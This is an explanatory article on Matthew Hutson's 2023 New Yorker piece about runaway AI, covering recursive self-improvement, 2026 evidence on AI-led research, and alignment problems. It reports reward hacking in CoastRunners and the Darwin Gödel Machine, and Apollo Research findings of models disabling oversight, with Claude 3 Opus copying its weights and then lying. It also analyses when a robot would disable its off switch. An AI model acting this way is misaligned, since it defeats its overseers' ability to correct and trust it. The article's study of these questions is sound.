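# Matthew Hutson's "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" (The New Yorker, 2023)

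## The article and the spring of 2023

"Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" is an article by the science writer Matthew Hutson about the fear that artificial intelligence could improve itself until people lose control of it. The New Yorker published it in May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4 and about two weeks before hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hutson wrote for general readers about an argument that mostly specialists had discussed, and he included the views of people who share the fear and of at least one who thinks it is overblown.

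Hutson has a bachelor's degree in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University and a master's in science writing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he wrote a thesis on AI and creativity, according to Fundación Bankinter's *Matthew Hutson*. He was once news editor of Psychology Today and wrote *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking*. By 2023 he was a contributing writer at The New Yorker, and he discussed the article with the podcast host Jeff Schechtman in WhoWhatWhy's *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?* while the magazine issue was still current. This account of the article relies on that interview and on pages that discuss the article, not on its text.

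"Runaway" in the title refers to a feedback loop. Hutson told Schechtman that an AI as good as people at programming could also program itself, and each better version could then help to build the next. He regarded stopping such a process as more a social problem than a technical one.

He also explained why an overview was hard to write. At an AI conference, he said, the person next to you at a research poster can have a doctorate in computer science and still not understand the poster, because everyone knows only one part of the field. Developers keep finding abilities in their models that they had not predicted, because they cannot tell from a model's inner workings how it does what it does.

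### Singularity, AGI, superintelligence and alignment

The *singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and people can no longer control or predict it. A machine could outdo people at most tasks and still do as they ask, so the first part of this definition does not imply the second. Schechtman introduced the idea to listeners in terms of intelligence, while Hutson, in his answers to WhoWhatWhy, emphasised control. Hutson added that people now thought the singularity more possible and closer than they had before. In a 2023 MetaFilter discussion of the article, also titled *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*, one commenter pointed out that Hutson treats the singularity as a bad thing from the start, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea, seemed to look forward to it.

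*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI about as capable as people in most domains. Hutson's definition includes common sense about other people and physical objects, and the ability to do most jobs. Other writers used a higher standard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote that spring of systems that could compete with humanity's best at almost any task. A system might meet Hutson's standard years before it met the institute's, so two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree about the technology. Hutson also didn't expect a test to settle whether a system had reached AGI. Decades ago, people considered chess a good measure of general intelligence, until computers mastered it without being able to do anything else. He thought the language models of 2023 could already pass for human in a short typed conversation,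 the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and he expected critics to answer each success by naming something else that AI could not do.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. The idea that a machine of roughly human ability might quickly make itself superintelligent is much older than chatbots. *Trust and Cooperation* traces it from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge in 1993 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. The paper also argues that the emphasis on intelligence may be misplaced. The threat may lie instead in the power people give to AI, since a system well below human ability could do terrible damage if somebody put it in charge of something dangerous enough.

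*Alignment* means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for six months of adjustments that made GPT-4 more factual, easier to steer and readier to refuse harmful requests. The paper *Extinction of the human species* uses it for a much larger worry, that a highly capable system whose goals differ from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. Hutson used the word in both senses. He told Schechtman that language models producing false or discriminatory text are already misaligned, and whenever someone speaks of aligning AI with human values, he asks whose values they mean.

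### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI announced GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023, and the software developer Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on a blog the same day. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then used people's ratings of its answers to shape its behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 also made up facts, made simple reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. OpenAI had correctly forecast how well it would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but conceded that some specific abilities remained hard to foresee, which bears directly on the fear of losing track of AI.

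Within days, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to halt AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale.

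The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed the total computation used in a training run as a workable proxy for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", so that a pause could apply above some threshold. According to the same document, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

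The letter's signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, whom Akhil (2023) listed beside Bengio and Russell in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The number of signatures passed 1,000 that month and eventually reached 31,810. These counts call for some caution because the letter leaked on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. This forced the Future of Life Institute to tighten its checks. The institute also acknowledged that some real signatories disagreed with parts of the text.

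The letter gave people several reasons to sign. It asked whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two are Hutson's subject, and someone worried about the first two could sign while thinking the singularity a fantasy. Many people who worked on AI policy objected strongly to the letter. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treated the details of that dispute as less important than the division it exposed, between people most concerned about the harm AI was already doing to society and those more concerned about powerful systems still to come. The institute responded to this criticism in its FAQs, where it called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers serious problems and denied that anyone had to choose between the two concerns.

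Geoffrey Hinton had not signed. His research on neural networks, mathematical models loosely based on the brain, underlies systems such as ChatGPT and won him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. On 1 May 2023, news broke that he had left Google, which had bought his company a decade earlier. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him and restated the company's commitment to a "responsible approach".

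Much of what Hinton said that week concerned misuse, including convincing fakes, lost jobs, and bad actors whom nobody could stop. Closer to Hutson's theme, he also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, adds that in March he had told CBS that computers might soon come up with ideas for improving themselves, and that people would have to think hard about how to control that. Two days after the news broke, he described AI as a fairly imminent "existential threat" at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to MIT Sloan. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) that day noted that the scientists who had laid the foundations of modern AI disagreed about what the dangers were and how to prevent them.

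On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that governments would need to regulate increasingly powerful models, as *Brave (in a) new world* recounts. Hutson's article was out by the following evening, when a MetaFilter thread about it opened. Its readers had already had two months of warnings. The editors of the magazine Asterisk began commissioning an issue on AI in January, when they expected their hardest job to be persuading outsiders to take the danger seriously. By the time the issue appeared, they were describing a "vibe shift", and in *Why Worry?* they cited a New Yorker essay, which they did not name, as part of it.

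The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its extinction statement on 30 May. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed at first. This time Hinton was among them, along with Bengio, Russell and the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

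Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask these laboratories to do anything in particular, which probably helps explain why their chief executives could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it was kept short because experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns, and a short text would let them see how many others shared those concerns.

But signatories could mean different things by the statement. Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed because AI seemed to belong in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that he later regretted not having paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also quoted three other writers, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take a significant scientific advance.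 The statement is therefore good evidence that by the end of May eminent people were willing to mention AI and extinction together, but much weaker evidence that they expected the rapid self-improvement Hutson had written about.

### Russell, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Hanson

At least four people appear in the article, according to pages that discuss it. This list is incomplete, so it doesn't show how balanced Hutson's article is.

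Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard textbook on AI. He told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that for a decade his research had centred on how people could forever keep power over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they are, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Russell believed that the danger came from the usual way of building AI, in which designers fix a goal and the machine gets better at reaching it. He has also studied when a machine would let people switch it off.

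One reader's online post about the article mentions Holden Karnofsky together with Russell. Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. In a series of blog posts, he had argued that this century could be the most important in human history, because AI might speed up science and technology enormously and so determine the long-run future.

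Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for about two decades. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. By 2023 he expected that if anyone built superintelligence with the methods then in use, it would kill everyone. He thought the pause letter asked for far too little, and his essay in Time that spring called for a complete shutdown.

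Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed with all of this. The university pointed readers to the article and summarized his view that people worry too much about the singularity, since an AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe". Hanson had debated the point with Yudkowsky at length in 2008. They disagreed about how fast a machine could improve itself and whether a single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

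## Could AI improve itself beyond control?

The argument that AI could improve itself beyond human control has four premises: AI becomes as good as people at AI research, it then improves AI, each improvement helps produce the next until AI far exceeds human ability, and people lose control at some point in the process. The conclusion depends on all four, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. For example, an AI might do excellent research but find each discovery harder than the last.

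I. J. Good, who worked alongside Alan Turing, made most of this argument in a short 1965 passage, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the reasoning shows that the machine could design a better successor, but not that the successor would be much better or that the series would go on for long. In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge called the result the singularity and expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, which would have been by 2023, the year of Hutson's article.

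In an interview with WhoWhatWhy, Hutson first described two techniques that researchers were already using. In *meta-learning*, an algorithm learns how to learn, much as a student might benefit from advice on how to study. In *neural architecture search*, researchers use AI algorithms to look for better AI algorithms. He then discussed the feedback loop that the article's title refers to, which he said "could accelerate very, very quickly". People call the fastest version of this "foom", after the comic-book sound effect for a superhero taking off, although the interview's transcript prints it as "boom".

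*Recursive self-improvement* means AI improving AI, with each gain helping to produce the next. This requires AI to get better at the work of improving AI. Techniques such as neural architecture search are far from this. If a search finds a better program for recognising images, the new program is no better than the old one at searching for architectures, so the process stops until a person starts it again.

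The essayist deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, thought journalists had accepted this leap far too easily. He counted four unproven developments: AI that can improve itself, superintelligence as a result, intentions of its own, and a wish to destroy humanity. Hutson's version doesn't need the last, since he thought even an AI trying to help could do fatal harm. It is harder to answer deBoer's complaint that nobody had defined runaway AI precisely enough for a prediction about it to be proved wrong.

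### Why returns decide the matter

Suppose an AI system improves itself in rounds, and each round makes it 10 percent more capable. After seven rounds, it is 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times as capable as at the start. Its capability roughly doubles every seven rounds for as long as the pattern holds.

Now suppose that the first round adds 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, with each gain half the last. Total capability is then 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ..., which approaches a limit of about 1.21. This system keeps improving itself forever but never gets more than about 21 percent better than it was at the start. Both systems look the same after one round, so developers can't tell from an impressive first result which of them they have built.

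*Takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, also depends on how long each round takes. At one year a round, steady gains of 10 percent double capability in a little over seven years, which gives governments and researchers some time to react. But a more capable AI might also work faster. If each round's duration is the previous one's divided by 1.1, the first seven rounds take about 5.4 years, the next seven 2.7 and the seven after that 1.4. Mathematically, an infinite number of rounds would fit into eleven years, but experiments take time and somebody has to build the chips, so the pattern must break at some point. Much of the disagreement about foom is over whether it breaks before or after AI has far surpassed people. If the gains keep halving, faster rounds get the system to its ceiling sooner but don't raise the ceiling.

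Without a self-improving AI to observe, people argued from precedent, and Yudkowsky used human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of an *Australopithecus* brain, and evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong pressure. Yudkowsky reasoned that if size were all that mattered, humans should have evolved much faster, so better algorithms must explain most of the difference. That would mean changes in design can bring enormous gains. Critics answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's case that people succeed mainly by passing knowledge on to one another, which looks much more like gradual accumulation by many contributors.

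Hanson's precedent was the history of technology. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that most innovation has been incremental, and that even in the industrial revolution, when change was fast, single inventions rarely changed everything at once. Neither precedent involves a researcher that can rewrite itself, so I don't expect either to persuade the other side.

### Hanson's objection

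The remark about pushing a button and destroying the universe, which George Mason University quoted from Hutson's article, condenses a case Hanson had been making all spring. *AI risk, again* (2023), his blog post of 3 March, described a Twitter feed full of people who thought it irresponsible to release models like ChatGPT because such a system might have killed everyone. His essay in Quillette followed six weeks later.

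Hanson thought foom required too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked on a very wide range of tasks, and kept working while capability grew by many orders of magnitude. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent pursuing its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically as it grew. Finally, its owners would have to fail to notice. Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one percent.

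If five steps must all happen and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. Counting steps is therefore of little use until someone defends a probability for each. Only moderate scepticism is needed to get near Hanson's figure, since five steps at 40 percent each give a total of about 1 percent.

Hanson's reasons for low probabilities were mostly economic. Sudden leaps in technology are rare, as are technologies that improve almost every ability and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Firms test and monitor their AIs in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. The best AI in each area also has competitors that are nearly as good, so the world would have defences against a system that started to misbehave. Hanson granted that AIs might behave strangely in unusual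 situations and deceive people when they could get away with it. He replied that people do this too, which is why we test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change. But he also thought that an economy dominated by AI might grow so fast that people alive today would see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

Hanson's critics had two main replies. The first was that the steps are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If an AI had found a much faster way to do AI research, broad gains would be more likely, because research draws on many skills, and its owners would have less time to notice anything. If the first step has a 50 percent chance and each later step has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 33 percent instead of 3. The second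 reply was that some steps may not be necessary. For example, an AI's goals don't have to change radically if they were wrong from the start.

The other reply was that developers do not know what their models can do, as Hutson had also noted. Hanson's readers pointed out that even ordinary software, which is much easier to inspect, has serious faults that go unnoticed for years. The Heartbleed bug was in one of the internet's main encryption libraries for about two years before anyone found it. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if unhappy customers left. That would catch failures that customers can see, but it would be little help with an AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to.

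By 2026 there was some evidence on whether owners would notice. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made that August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and roughly the 50 most pressing went to human reviewers. Hanson was right that a developer would watch its AI closely, though software does nearly all of the monitoring.

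Outside evaluators were less sure that anyone could tell how capable the models were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Failing to notice this would be much less serious than failing to notice a takeover, but Hanson's argument relies on owners seeing trouble early. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

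### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Hutson returned to self-improvement in June 2025, in an article for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* reproduces long extracts. The article describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal for a system that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never feasible in practice, so the newer system makes a change and tests whether it helped.

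The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run code. In each round the system picks one agent from its collection and tells the language model to make one change that might improve the agent's coding. It then scores the new agent on a set of programming problems. Many evolutionary methods keep only the best performers, but this one also keeps weaker agents because they may have excellent descendants. The agents are themselves made of code, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving agents.

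The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two tests. On SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia, the lead author, told Hutson that the team was "really surprised" that the agent could write such complicated code by itself. Versions without self-improvement did significantly worse. That comparison matters more for the runaway argument than the scores themselves, because it suggests that earlier gains helped produce later ones.

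But the language model stayed the same. The system improved the code around the model, including its tools for editing files and its ways of handling long texts and checking its work. Better tools can get more out of a fixed model, but presumably only up to a limit. To get past that limit, the system would have to train a better model, which takes far more computing power and time than editing a program.

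We can't learn much about returns from the scores either. If we treat the score as a measure of capability, going from 20 to 50 percent in 80 rounds is an average gain of just over 1 percent a round. The same average could come from steady gains or from large early gains that later shrank. The system also needed a reliable test to identify which changes were improvements. When the researchers rewarded agents for not making things up, one agent hacked the method for tracking whether it was making things up.

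IEEE Spectrum reported on the subject again in 2026. According to a summary that May in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), people were still involved, but design cycles were getting shorter, and one researcher told Spectrum that truly self-improving systems were "right around the corner". Semafor added that, in a survey of 25 AI experts the year before, all but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. The survey was small and the experts said only that an explosion could happen, but deBoer's description of an idea supported mainly by credulous journalists no longer fits. Scientific American was more cautious, writing that Good's runaway systems had not arrived, although computers could already improve themselves in narrow domains.

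### AI doing AI research in 2026

The best evidence that AI is approaching human skill at research comes from the companies that build it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The test took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research, so this is stronger evidence than a test of coding alone. But the test covers only moments that people found hard, and it doesn't measure whether Claude can plan a good research programme.

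Models can also work alone for much longer. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The essay also reports that models went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark to nearly all of them within fifteen months. It acknowledges that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show whether AI is speeding up AI development.

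Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) kept the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to IT之家, Anthropic used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, on which "leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

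To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as work logs and Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated the work was. This method has an obvious weakness, since Claude was grading how its own maker used it, but a constant bias would not explain a rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

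The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26 percent were a share of time and Claude finished all of it instantly, with everything else unchanged, the work would still take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The slowest remaining parts limit the overall speed, and some of them, such as a long training run, take the same time whether a person or an AI designed them.

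This helps to reconcile Anthropic's estimate with what Google DeepMind reported a month later. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. A company can automate much of its research without producing better models any sooner.

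METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, looking at internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

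The estimate is very uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Salvaggio stressed that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. The finding may still be right, but outsiders can't check the most important part of it.

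The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single doubling of pace is weak evidence for that. To show that gains compound, the faster pace would have to lead to another speed-up of similar size, and then another, and so far there has been time to observe one at most. The finding does count against the expectation that AI's help with research would have become irrelevant by now. It is also compatible with Hanson's picture of rapid change spread across several competing firms.

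The premise that people could lose control has the least direct evidence, because nobody has yet built an AI that develops its successors without people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* recounts several scenarios, the most extreme being one in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic fears that rare cases of misalignment could then compound along with the models' abilities, becoming more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. Shorter rounds of improvement would also leave people less time to find these faults.

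## Why an AI might do what nobody wanted

Self-improvement would be much less frightening if people could count on the improved AI to do what they wanted. Hutson's article uses several examples to explain why they might not be able to. The most general difficulty is that an AI may do exactly what someone asks and still leave that person worse off. Hutson calls this the King Midas problem, as quoted in one reader's online post. In the legend, Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets his wish and starves. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) also mentions Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to fetch water and causes a flood because he can't stop them.

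Hutson told WhoWhatWhy that if you ask a robot for coffee and tell it to hurry, it might smash a wall or trample the cat on its way to the kitchen. You could add a rule about the cat, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Hutson expected smarter systems to make this worse because they are better at finding loopholes. That is true of a system that searches for the best way to satisfy the literal words, but one that tries to work out what you meant should get better at that as it gets smarter. Current language models can usually identify trampling the cat as something you wouldn't want. Progress in AI has probably eased the difficulty of wording instructions more than any other part of the problem.

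### The boat race and the dog treat

The article's boat race was a real experiment. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent to play a video game called CoastRunners using *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

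The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score, the only measure it had of how well it was playing, was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) used CoastRunners to illustrate a risk of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, as they did in this game, where the boat could hit three more targets every time it circled. Rewards with a particular mathematical form avoid this problem. In a simple version, every point on the course has a number that rises towards the finish, and a move earns the new number minus the old one. A boat that goes from 3 to 8 earns 5,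 and loses 5 if it goes back, so driving in a circle earns nothing overall.

This fix works because people can define progress around a racecourse. It is much harder to measure progress towards a good essay or a fair decision. OpenAI suggested that agents could instead imitate people, or learn from people's judgements of their behaviour, but warned that these methods might have their own faults.

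Hutson's "dog treat problem" is that an AI graded on its performance may cheat or deceive you to get the treat, as he told WhoWhatWhy. In training, the treat is only a number. He compared the problem to teaching to the test. It is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. When people do the grading, an answer that only looks right to them earns the same reward as a correct one.

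Midas and the dog have different problems. Midas asked for the wrong thing, and a more careful wish would have saved him. The dog may know what its owner wants but have found an easier way to get the treat, so a clearer command won't help, though closer supervision might. The boat race has something of both problems, because the researchers chose a poor measure of what they wanted and the agent exploited it.

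### Goals of its own, and the paper clips

Hutson also described a hypothetical AI so smart that it generates its own goals, decides that people are in its way and kills them. Better instructions and better grading wouldn't reliably prevent this, because such an AI could do well on every test until it no longer needed to.

But "its own goals" could mean goals an AI adopts as a means to the task it already has. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a line by Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The phrase could also mean that an AI would come to want something unconnected with any task, which is a much stronger claim.

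Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has results that bear on the weaker claim. It found that several leading models would try to disable oversight or deceive their developers, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, then lied about it. The researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, so the results show that models can deceive people to achieve a goal, but not that they choose the goal themselves.

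The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip thought experiment shows how an AI could harm people without hating them. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paper clips as it can. In Hutson's telling, the AI works out that it could make more paper clips from the atoms in people. Its goal has no upper limit and gives people no value, so it treats them, like everything else, as raw material.

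The AI in the story is assumed to be powerful enough to beat everyone who tries to stop it, and to pursue a single quantity without limit. The thought experiment shows that great intelligence is compatible with a foolish goal, at least if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, though it can't show that anyone will build such a machine. The machine might well realise that nobody wanted this, as many people's first reaction suggests, but that would change its behaviour only if it cared what people wanted, and nothing in the story makes it care.

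### Whose values?

The obvious remedy is to make AI care about human values, which raises Hutson's question of whose values those are. He told WhoWhatWhy that there is no single set, since people across the political spectrum disagree about, for example, how much freedom to give up for safety. Even a set that everyone accepted would be hard to apply. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid harming people, but they don't settle what counts as harm, and a list of what counts in every situation would never end. Hutson concluded that getting AI to behave in ways we can all agree are good is "an impossible task".

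If he is right, "aligned with human values" doesn't describe a goal engineers could work toward. Alignment then involves a technical problem, how to make an AI reliably do what somebody intends, and a political one, who that somebody should be and what the rest of us may refuse. Solving only the technical problem would give whoever controls the AI a powerful system that reliably does what they want, which could be a disaster for everyone else.

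Disagreement matters less for the dangers that worried Hutson most. People who argue about freedom and safety still agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paper clips. An AI could avoid extinction-level mistakes without settling any political dispute if it gave enough weight to what almost everyone accepts. Hutson's point about disagreement is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI can be perfectly aligned, but only a weak reason to doubt that we can build one that doesn't kill us.

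### The Off-Switch Game

Some of the article's readers thought people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a machine would let people switch it off. In their model, a robot is trying to benefit a person but isn't sure whether the action it is considering would be good or bad for that person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

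Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its switch alone, even without an instinct for obedience, because the person will switch it off only when the action would be a mistake.

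People make mistakes too. If the person answers wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting. At 40 percent the two are equal, and above that the robot would act without permission.

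The 40 percent is also the robot's own chance of being wrong, and the same rule holds at other levels of confidence. Let *p* be the probability, above one half, that the action is good, and let *e* be the probability that the person judges it wrongly. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better whenever *e* is less than 1 − *p*. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure of itself defers only if it thinks the person's error rate is below 1 percent. This is a worry with superintelligence, because a machine far more capable than people might have good reason to be that confident.

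Sometimes an AI shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also found that a robot that is too sure of itself is hard to correct, but that too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

The result relies on several assumptions:

- The robot really is trying to benefit the person, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value.
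- The person knows enough about the proposed action to judge it.
- Asking costs nothing.
- There is one person and one decision.
- The robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch.

The last assumption matters because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. The assumption that there is only one person raises Hutson's question again, since the same action may be worth +10 to one person and −10 to another.

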